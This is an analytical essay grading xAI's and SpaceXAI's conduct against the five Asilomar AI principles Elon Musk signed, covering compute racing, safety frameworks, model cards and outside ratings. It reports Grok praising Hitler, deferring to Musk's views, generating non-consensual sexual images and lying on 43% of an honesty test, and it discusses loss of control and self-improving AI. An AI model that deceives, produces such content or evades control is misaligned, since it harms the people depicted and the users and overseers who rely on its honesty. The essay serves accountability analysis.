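# Elon Musk's signature on the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and the conduct of xAI

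## What Musk signed in 2017 and how to test conduct against it

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 voluntary statements on how people should develop artificial intelligence (AI). They came out of the Beneficial AI conference, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran in January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California. FLI is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from powerful technology. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, signed the principles that month and started the AI company xAI six years later.

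Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers and announced it in July. According to Quartz, it began as a Nevada public-benefit corporation (a business with a stated public purpose alongside profit) and had dropped that status by May 2024. xAI took over X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. It now offers its AI products, chiefly the Grok family of models, under the name SpaceXAI, according to it-daily's *Following the merger*.

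How well xAI's conduct fits Musk's signature depends on the exact words he signed and on how much a signature of this kind commits the signer to.

### How the conference produced the text

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) organisers collected views from existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and condensed them into a draft. They surveyed attendees before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups debated the wording, in several cases producing competing versions of a single principle, and a final survey measured support for each version among all the attendees. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that at least 90% of participants supported each of the final 23 principles.

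A threshold that high favours statements that few people could reject. One attendee, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, called most of the proposals "generic platitudes" in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), but he also passed on a report that some tables nearly came to blows over them. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who took part and signed, described the work as "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*).

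### Musk's endorsement

The evidence that Musk signed is solid. In January 2017 GeekWire reported that he was among more than 800 signers and had drawn attention to the principles in a series of tweets. FLI itself listed him as a signatory in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

Musk was also much closer to the project than most signatories. He had given FLI $10 million in 2015, and the conference programme FLI published, *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), thanks him as a sponsor and lists him on a panel about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that the panellists passed a microphone along the line, each saying that superintelligence was possible, until Musk said "No" and the room laughed, because everyone knew his views.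 He later said, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending."

According to Big Think, Musk also expected that an AI as smart as the most inventive human would surpass all of humanity within "a matter of days". He thought a good future required a fast link between brains and machines, and AI power that anyone could get, because a small group holding it alone could become dictators. These views on self-improving AI and superintelligence were stronger than those in the principles, so it is hard to argue that he signed the clauses on these subjects without understanding them.

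### What the five clauses require

Five of the 23 principles apply most directly to a company that builds advanced AI. The wording below comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It is the only one of the five that names who has to act. It requires cooperation to stop competitors from skimping on safety. The reasoning also came up at the conference. As Slate Star Codex put it, if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to arrive gains a huge advantage, both will probably skip the safety testing.

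Principle 5 does not forbid speed or scale. A company could build the largest computing site in the world in record time and still comply, provided it worked with its rivals on safety standards and kept to them. A small, slow company that refused all such contact would fall short. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Lin makes a similar distinction ("Competition is good, and an arms race is bad") and asks how anyone gets competitors to cooperate. Musk said in 2017 that AI companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor who races will crush one who does not (Conn, 2017, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*). His argument is a serious defence of racing, but it does not justify cutting corners on safety, which is what Principle 5 is about.

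Principle 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." These are weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. The principle's title, "AI Arms Race", makes it easy to misapply to companies competing over chips and models. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, for example, summarises the principles as a guard against "detrimental competition such as an AI arms race". FLI ruled out that reading within weeks, in a footnote to *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) that limits Principle 18 to lethal autonomous weapons and assigns racing between companies to Principle 5. The accusation that Musk broke the "arms race principle" by building data centres quickly therefore falls under Principle 5, not Principle 18.

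Principle 18 is awkward to apply even to weapons. It names no actor, and a race requires at least two participants, though a single supplier can contribute to one. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, complained to Conn that the principle has no "operational form" and that each side will point at the other, claim that it is only making its own weapons more accurate, and ask its opponent to relax.

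Principle 21 calls for planning against the risks of AI, above all catastrophic or existential ones, and for work to reduce them. These efforts must be "commensurate with their expected impact". In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), Lin questioned the word "commensurate", asking whether effort should follow the probability of a disaster, the size of the damage, or the two multiplied together. If they are multiplied, a harm to everyone on Earth outweighs other risks even at odds of 0.000001 percent. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk, thought the clause too vague for a different reason. He thought attention should go where it is useful, and the largest risk may be one that nobody can do much about.

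These objections make it impossible to calculate how much safety work is enough, but Principle 21 still requires some planning. Another way to set the standard, without settling the mathematics, is to use the developer's own estimate of the danger. In 2014, Metz recalls, Musk wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Someone who believes that owes more precaution under the principle than someone who thinks the danger is a fantasy.

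Principle 22 deals with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI. It covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could quickly make them far better or more numerous, and says that they must be under "strict safety and control measures". The principle therefore permits self-improving AI under that condition. Its scope is unclear mainly because "designed" seems to exclude a system that speeds up AI research as a side effect of being good at programming, and because "strict" is undefined. Experts also had not settled whether self-improvement would bring a fast takeoff, a slow one or none, which was the subject of a panel at the workshop before the conference.

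Principle 23 states that people should develop superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit humanity as a whole "rather than one state or organization". Lin told Conn that it might be the most ambitious principle, since everyone will propose their own ethics as the shared one. The second half is easier to test conduct against, because there are records of ownership and control.

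Principles 5, 18 and 23 use "should", while 21 and 22 use "must". The difference is small because no one enforces either word, but it does suggest that the conference considered risk planning and control of self-improving systems less negotiable.

### How far the signature reaches

The Asilomar AI Principles have no legal force. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hoped they would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals", according to its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). When California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018, FLI welcomed the vote but conceded in the same announcement that they "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Anyone can sign online, and 5,720 people have. The text includes no duty to report and no complaints procedure.

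Musk also signed as an individual, six years before xAI existed. A fair objection is that his personal statement of belief did not become xAI's policy when he founded the company, and that its engineers and outside investors promised nothing. His circumstances had also changed by then. In 2017 he sat on the board of OpenAI, an independent AI laboratory that, as Metz reports, he had helped create in 2015 with the goal of building superintelligence under safeguards. He left the board in February 2018, according to R&D World, and xAI was a new company under his own control.

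The case for applying it anyway rests on Musk's control. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that he held 85.1% of SpaceX's voting power shortly before the company went public, and SpaceX told prospective investors that he would still "be able to control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval" afterwards. Principle 5 addresses teams that develop AI, so it covers a man who endorses it and then assembles such a team. He also had not abandoned the principles by 2023, when he signed FLI's letter calling for a pause in AI training, which quotes them.

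The signature is therefore a fair standard for decisions that Musk makes or could reverse, such as what the company spends on safety, what it publishes and which contracts it accepts. It is a poor standard for an engineer's mistake that he never heard of. If the company falls short, that would show that Musk acted against his stated beliefs, not that he broke a contract.

### Whether the text deserves the weight

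Some scholars think the principles were a bad instrument from the start. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) traces the method to a 1975 conference, also at Asilomar, where 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. The scientists considered it a success partly because they avoided stringent regulation. Blue and Hogan argue that FLI repeated the pattern with a worse conflict of interest, because an invited group, many of them with money in AI, decided what responsible AI meant and nobody else had a say. They cite a warning from Paul Berg, who organised the 1970s meetings, that such self-governance fails once corporate scientists dominate a field.

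Their paper has factual slips. It puts attendance at over 1,000, whereas Conn's list has about 160 names, and it counts Meredith Whittaker among the absent industry critics, although the caption to the group photograph includes her. The attendance figure, if anything, understates how select the meeting was, while the error about Whittaker slightly weakens the complaint about exclusion. Neither undermines the point about interests, which fits Musk uncomfortably well, since he was a donor, sponsor, panellist and signatory before he owned an AI company. Bill Hibbard makes a related objection in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, arguing that without openness about AI systems, the public has to trust technology elites both to follow the principles and to resolve their ambiguities.

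The usual reply is that nobody meant the principles to work as a law. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed them, called them "just a start". Lin thought norms much better than nothing, but expected "a rough ride" if they became the primary line of defence. FLI has since largely come to agree with its critics. *FLI's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes consensus principles as a welcome but insufficient first step, and in its recommendations for the 2023 *UK AI Safety Summit*, FLI says of AI companies that "we cannot trust them to self-regulate". The two camps therefore largely agree that the principles cannot restrain a company, though they can still show what a signatory once thought a responsible developer would do.

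### Grading conduct clause by clause

Because the wording is so loose, it is best to quote each clause and decide what would satisfy or breach it before turning to the evidence. Otherwise, one will read the vague words to fit the verdict one already favours. A reasonable reading of the five clauses gives the following.

| Principle | Conduct that would satisfy it | Conduct that would breach it |
|---|---|---|
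| 5, Race Avoidance | Joint work with rivals on safety standards, and keeping to them under pressure | Skipping or thinning out safety tests to release sooner; refusing joint safety work |
| 18, AI Arms Race | Declining work on lethal autonomous weapons, or backing limits on them | Supplying such weapons, or the AI that runs them, to a military competing to field them |
| 21, Risks | A plan with tests, staff and thresholds, in proportion to the danger the company's own leader describes | No plan, or one far smaller than his warnings imply |
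| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Close monitoring, restricted access and a working way to halt AI that builds its successors | Running such systems without these controls |
| 23, Common Good | Wide sharing of benefits, and some outside say over aims | Building superintelligence mainly for one owner, company or state |

The evidence comes next, including Musk's own explanation, followed by a comparison with rival companies, because a practice common to the whole industry reveals little about Musk in particular. A shared failing would not excuse him, since several signatories may have fallen short together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the same text, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also counts research leaders at OpenAI among its endorsers. One source for the comparison is FLI's AI Safety Index, in which independent experts rate companies; the Summer 2026 edition covers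 nine of them in six domains. FLI coordinated the principles and once took $10 million from Musk, so the index's grades need support from other evidence.

Each clause then gets one of four grades. Conduct is *consistent* if the company does what the clause requires. It is *contrary* if the company does what the clause rules out, or fails to do what it requires, when Musk could have decided otherwise. It is *in tension* if the company complies only partly, or makes the clause's aim harder to reach without plainly violating the clause. A clause is *untestable* if its wording is too loose or the public evidence is too thin to judge the conduct, and this grade counts neither for nor against Musk.

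## The race to scale and cooperation with rivals

Two of Musk's actions in March 2023 are hard to reconcile. On 9 March he incorporated X.AI Corp., his own AI company, in Nevada. Thirteen days later, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, which he signed, calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

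Musk may have wanted to delay his rivals while he caught up. The dates are consistent with this but do not prove it. xAI had no model yet, so the pause would have restricted it only once it was ready to overtake GPT-4. By xAI's own account, the first Grok, released in November 2023, fell short of GPT-4, and the proposed six months had already passed by then. The letter also called on laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would check. This request is close to what Principle 5 requires, and xAI's later conduct is easier to test against it than against the pause.

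### How fast the company grew

In April 2024 xAI began converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre. *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of AI sites, puts the site's capacity by 2 September at the peak performance of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Workers began clearing land for a second Memphis site in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces that site's growth using satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures.

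| Date | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 13 January 2026 | 276,000 | 278,000 | 554,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | 276,000 | 556,000 | 832,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | 276,000 | 1,112,000 | 1,388,000 |

The total rose 13.9-fold in 21.4 months, which is 3.8 doublings, or one every 5.6 months on average. Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. An error of up to that size in the June total would put the doubling time between 5 and 6.5 months.

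Rivals have built at a similar rate. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single AI site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Musk's largest site doubled slightly faster over the same period, about every 6.2 months. Colossus 1 lost the record in June 2025, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites held it in turn for the next year. Colossus 2 then took it back. By November 2026, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, which serves the AI company Anthropic, was ahead on power, at 1,037 megawatts to 946, though the two were close to tied given the margin of error.

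Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the two Memphis sites at $48.7 billion, and expects an extension of Colossus 2 in early 2027 to raise the total to about $71 billion. On SpaceX's second-quarter earnings call, Musk said capacity, then 1.4 gigawatts, should be closer to ten gigawatts than five by the end of 2027, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*.

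xAI has shown signs of haste. Epoch AI notes that xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval would come faster there. That may be poor environmental conduct, but it falls outside Principle 5, which is about safety standards for AI systems.

Musk also planned to release models faster. On 28 June 2026 he wrote that SpaceX would release a new model, trained entirely from scratch, every month for the rest of the year, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*. At least two models arrived on that schedule, Grok 4.5 on 8 July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Musk then promised Grok 4.7 for about 12 September. It is doubtful that these models were all trained from scratch. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) attributes part of the improvement in Grok 4.6 to a longer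 training run on an AI-generated dataset, which does not establish that it was. The larger Grok 5 was due before the end of 2026, according to the software vendor CometAPI.

A monthly release cycle is more relevant to Principle 5 than the size of the buildings, because it leaves about four weeks between releases for all testing, including any by outsiders. It does not prove that the company skipped tests.

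### Who uses the computers

SpaceXAI lets rivals use some of its computing capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic, one of Musk's main competitors, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI also lists it as a user of Colossus 2. Without Colossus 1, SpaceXAI could have been using at most 1,112,000 H100-equivalents in June. It was using fewer, because it shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, the AI coding company that SpaceX bought for $60 billion. Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing from October 2026 to June 2029 (Lawler and Peters, 2026, *X ai*), or about $30 billion in all.

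Training Grok uses only part of the company's computing capacity. Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) reports that the company trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. Colossus 2 alone had about 220,000 chips that spring.

SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, took in $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $818 million in the first. The Decoder attributes most of the increase to leasing out Colossus. One unnamed customer, probably Anthropic, paid about $1.52 billion of the quarter's revenue. The segment still lost $3.73 billion in the first half of the year. Some investors saw the Anthropic deal as a change of business. In *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), the fund manager Cathie Wood predicts that SpaceX will turn Colossus from a source of "massive losses" into a profitable cloud service.

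The leases weaken the charge that Musk built all of this to win a race of his own, but they do much less to advance the aim of Principle 5. Chips rented to Anthropic still serve a frontier developer, so the leases change who is racing without slowing the race. The cooperation is also purely commercial and doesn't require the companies to agree on safety standards.

Grok has been close to the front but not in the lead. When Grok 4.5 appeared, Quartz (2026) noted that it did not beat the largest recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Grok 4.6 did better. The AI start-up Cognition placed it above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. That ranking dates from August, and by December both Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models. Grok appears to be further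 behind commercially. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov (2026) in June did not expect it to become a front-runner with business customers.

### Musk's reasons for racing

Musk's 2017 remark that AI companies "kind of have to race" was about firms already in the market, which a faster competitor could crush. It explains why xAI built quickly once it existed, but not why he founded it, since in early 2023 he had no company selling general-purpose AI models.

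The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene took a harsher view of racing in comments to Conn that same year. He argued that cutting corners on safety amounts to saying "My private good takes precedence over the public good", and that it makes sense only for someone who expects an outsized share of the rewards. Greene was criticising racing at the expense of safety, so his argument applies to Musk only if xAI did too little safety work.

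By 2026 Musk sounded more resigned. "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," he told The Economist in July, adding that one could be sad about it or "join the club" (quoted in The News International, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, 2026). He went further at a meeting with Cursor's staff in August, where, according to The Information, he said that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control and that his company must therefore build it before others do (relayed in Landymore, *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, 2026).

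Landymore objects that the conclusion does not follow, because it hardly matters who builds a system first if nobody can control it. But a system that has escaped control may still act on what its makers trained into it, much as adults act on their upbringing after their parents have lost any say, in which case it matters a great deal who trains it. Musk does claim a difference of this kind. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him calling Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors.

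The more general case for xAI is that if the race will happen anyway, a safer participant is better than none. Suppose the leading company's AI would end in disaster with probability *p*, and a more careful newcomer's with a lower probability *q*. The newcomer has a chance *s* of finishing first, and its arrival makes everyone hurry, which adds *r* to the risk whoever wins. The risk is *p* without the newcomer and *s*(*q* + *r*) + (1 − *s*)(*p* + *r*) with it, which simplifies to *p* − *s*(*p* − *q*) + *r*. Entering lowers the risk only if *s*(*p* − *q*) is greater than *r*. For example, a newcomer that is ten percentage points safer but has a one-in-five chance of winning does more harm than good if its arrival adds more than two percentage points of risk.

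Musk's position is weak on these terms. Grok has trailed the leaders, so *s* is modest, and a company that doubles its computing power about every six months gives its rivals good reason to hurry. Musk also assumes that loss of control is inevitable whoever builds the system. If so, *p* and *q* are nearly equal unless the argument about upbringing is right, and to rely on that argument he would need evidence that Grok's training produces better values than Claude's or GPT's.

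The same argument justifies every new entrant. Musk helped found OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google, the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk then started xAI as an alternative to both. Each founder could sincerely believe that their company was the careful one, and each new company added to the pressure on the rest. One of them may be right, but sincerity is not enough to establish which, so anyone who relies on this argument has a particular reason to let outsiders check.

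### Cooperation on safety

Before 2026 xAI cooperated a little with its rivals on safety. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it signed safety commitments along with fifteen other companies. It did not help found the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 for joint safety work, and it did not join when Amazon and Meta did in 2024. xAI also took no part when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results.

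In July 2026 Musk proposed that AI companies review each other's models. In September he compared the idea to the film-rating system on the All-In podcast, according to *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review*, a summary posted by SmokingJoe (2026). The proposal comes closer to the wording of Principle 5 than anything else Musk has said about AI since founding xAI. But film ratings warn the audience without stopping the film, and competitors reviewing each other may be tempted to be lenient or to delay a strong rival. Still, the 2025 exchange showed that two companies can review each other's models without waiting for the whole industry. Musk could have offered Grok 4.7 to Anthropic, already his tenant, for testing before release.

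A larger opportunity to cooperate came on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should leave more time between major advances so that safety work can catch up. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) explains that Amodei proposed first giving outside evaluators employee-level access inside the leading laboratories, then coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually a global agreement that includes China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Musk replied, "Dario is right."

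Musk's three-word post endorsed a slowdown but committed SpaceXAI to nothing. He posted it on about the day he had set for the launch of Grok 4.7. President Trump then rejected the idea of pacing AI, and by 17 September, Grech writes, neither Musk nor Altman had defended it. SpaceXAI does not appear to have followed the post with a delay of its own or with embedded evaluators. In October, after Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", Musk announced that SpaceXAI would be renamed SpaceXSI, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* that he set no date. The closest step to outside evaluation came through the government. On 3 December, Reuters reported, the White House said that SpaceX and five other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors would not necessarily have the same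 access as employees, and the deadline has not yet passed.

Musk has one good excuse for going no further with his rivals. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The three words had helped to put Musk's company in court within a week, although Grech's subtitle says that they cost him nothing. Competition law is a real obstacle to any agreement on pace, since rivals who agree to hold back a product look much like a cartel. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one, and he seems to be right about the most useful steps. SpaceXAI can admit evaluators or lengthen its own testing without an agreement with a competitor. The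 lawsuit also cannot explain the three years before it.

Musk's conduct is *in tension* with the duty to cooperate in Principle 5. He controls xAI, but he has mostly left to others the steps he could take alone, while planning a release every month and a fivefold increase in computing power. The scale of Colossus does not count against him by itself. Refusing joint safety work would have made the grade *contrary*, but he has argued for such work in public, and xAI has signed some shared commitments.

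## Safety practice and self-improving AI

Under Principle 5, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. The fairest way to check whether xAI cut corners is to use the standards it accepted for itself.

### What xAI promised in Seoul

xAI's main safety pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed in Seoul in May 2024. In the British government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the major AI companies now "agree on basic safety standards".

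*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) is much more specific than the Asilomar principles. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, in a form that lets people assess whether a model has crossed them. Each company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below a threshold. The companies also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations.

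xAI (2025) met the deadline with a draft dated 10 February, but only in form. Most of the thresholds read "X%", with an example figure in brackets. xAI conceded that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed" and promised an update within three months. The final version took six.

The draft also covered only "future models not currently in development". xAI (2025) later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 in about September 2024, so the draft did not cover Grok 4, and no xAI safety framework applied to the model when it was released.

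### The launch of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, its training used more than ten times as much computing power as its predecessor's. It came without a model card, the report in which a developer sets out a model's abilities, risks and test results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, writes that xAI did not answer when asked whether a card existed. Hendrycks said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

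Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major laboratories. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their safety reports were ready, but they usually did publish something. Marks's main complaint, which was hard to answer, was that without the results nobody outside xAI could tell whether the tests were sound or whether more safeguards were needed.

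On 8 July 2025, the version of Grok then running on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been "too eager to please". On 9 July, he and his team presented Grok 4 for an hour without mentioning the episode, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) points out.

xAI deleted the posts, apologised for the "horrific behavior" and blamed a code update that had added lines to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation. Willison (2025) passes on a good objection from Ian Bicking, a software developer. A small change to the prompt does not turn other companies' models into racists, so if it did so here, xAI's underlying safety work was too loose.

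Grok 4 had related faults. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. xAI found both problems after release, changed the prompts and published the changes. The repair was quick and open, but ordinary questions had triggered both faults, and modest testing would probably have caught them.

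xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the launch and on the same day as the final framework. The table below sets its results beside the example limits in the February draft.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Human experts | Grok 4 with safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (VCT) | 15% | 22.1% | 60% |
| Finding errors in biology protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 38.4% | 47% |
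| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | not given | 87% |
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 30% | not given | 43% |
| Hazardous hacking knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | not given | 79% |

Grok 4 did not necessarily break these limits, because the draft offered them only as examples and applied them to models with safeguards on, whereas xAI measured Grok 4's knowledge with the safeguards removed. The scores do show how much potentially dangerous knowledge the safeguards had to block. xAI reported that it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons, that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of plainly harmful requests in its main refusal tests, and that the overall risk was low.

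But those results are for the version on sale in August, so they do not establish which filters were running on 9 July. For six weeks, the public had access to a model that outscored expert virologists on a test of laboratory skill, but had no way of knowing what safeguards, if any, the model had against malicious use.

xAI may well have run proper tests, but it cut corners by launching its most powerful model a day after a serious public failure, with no safety framework that covered the model and no published test results. Musk presented the model himself and could have delayed the launch. His conduct on this launch was *contrary* to Principle 5.

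### The record since Grok 4

The company did improve. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September and covered pre-release tests, and the company published further cards with Grok 4.1 in November and Grok 4.20 the next April. Not all of this was voluntary, since by the end of 2025 xAI was presenting its framework as a way to comply with California's new transparency law for frontier AI.

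A worse failure than the one in July came in early 2026, when Grok for weeks produced sexual images of real people without their consent (CNN, 2026). The European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened investigations in January. According to The Decoder, a former xAI employee told The Verge, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." By the same account, Musk pushed to make the model less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship.

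Anonymous former employees may hold grudges, and the model cards show that "zero" is an exaggeration. The claim about Musk is more important, because it concerns his own decisions, and it is plausible. He would have known about a fault that continued for weeks, in public, on a social network that he owns and uses constantly.

Staff departures are weaker evidence. CNN reported in February that two co-founders had quit within 24 hours, which left half of the founders at xAI. But several of those who left used money from the SpaceX merger to start their own companies, so they may have left for reasons other than safety.

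SpaceXAI's safety reporting in the summer of 2026 was mixed. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 launched without a model card. The byline appears to belong to an AI program, so the report needs confirmation, and SpaceXAI did publish a card for that model. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (SpaceXAI, 2026) is dated 12 August, the day the model launched. Five days later the company corrected some of its results, including those on hacking, self-harm and honesty. SpaceXAI deserves credit for listing the corrections, but errors in three safety tests are what one would expect from a company trying to release a model every month.

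The best result came from an outside evaluator, LatchBio, a biology software company that tests whether models refuse dangerous requests disguised as research while still helping with routine work. A later version of Grok 4.6 did better than any other model LatchBio had tested, and much better than earlier versions. SpaceXAI can evidently build strong safeguards when it tries, though it seems to have finished these after the launch.

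Grok 4.7 was released on 21 September, nine days after the date Musk had given. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the model has new safeguards and that, according to the company, it set records for blocking malicious biology and hacking requests. LatchBio's finding on the previous model makes the biology claim believable. However, both records concern misuse by people and provide little evidence about whether the model itself would stay under control.

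Over the whole period, xAI's conduct is *in tension* with the corner-cutting half of Principle 5, the same grade as for cooperation. The Grok 4 launch and the image affair were serious lapses, but SpaceXAI now publishes test results and has fixed some of the weaknesses they exposed.

### Outside ratings and checks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of xAI with its rivals. Its experts grade the companies using public material and survey answers from the companies, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives the overall results and those for four of the domains. "Existential safety" refers to plans for keeping far more powerful AI under control.

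| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |

xAI came seventh of nine. In the previous edition it had been fourth with a D, according to Fortune (2025), so the panel thought it had got worse while it was publishing more. Its framework grade was actually slightly better than those of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba, which finished above it overall.

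The index and the text Musk signed both come from FLI, so they are not independent tests of each other. The index also depends heavily on disclosure, so a secretive company can score lower than its actual practices warrant. Neither limitation is likely to explain a gap of two points on a scale of about four.

Microsoft provides some independent support. It states in its catalogue entry for *Grok 4* that, in its own tests, the model was "less aligned" than others it offers directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). Microsoft is a major partner of OpenAI, but it was also selling access to Grok 4, so it had little commercial reason to warn customers about it.

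Musk has a better record on government oversight. In August 2024 he publicly backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill would have bound xAI, so Musk's support for it is the strongest evidence that he still held the beliefs he endorsed in 2017.

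The company has also accepted some checks. In May 2026 it signed a testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI-testing body. The December 2026 commitment to hire an outside auditor, which Reuters reported, also requires SpaceX to form an internal safety team. These steps could matter a good deal, but they are recent, and their value depends on what the testers see and whether a bad result can delay a release.

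### Planning in proportion to the danger

Measured against Musk's own estimate of the danger, which is the standard used here for Principle 21, xAI's framework has gone backwards.

The final 2025 version from xAI (2025) contained two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of 1,000 questions. MASK works by asking a model a question neutrally, then again in a situation that rewards lying, and counting how often the second answer contradicts the first. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions, which was within the limit.

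AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues harmful aims of its own. That seems right, because a model could be truthful in conversation and still resist being switched off. A limit of one lie in two would also be lax even for a test of honesty. The February draft had proposed more relevant measures of whether Grok valued power, wanted to spread copies of systems like itself and accepted correction, but xAI left them out of the final version.

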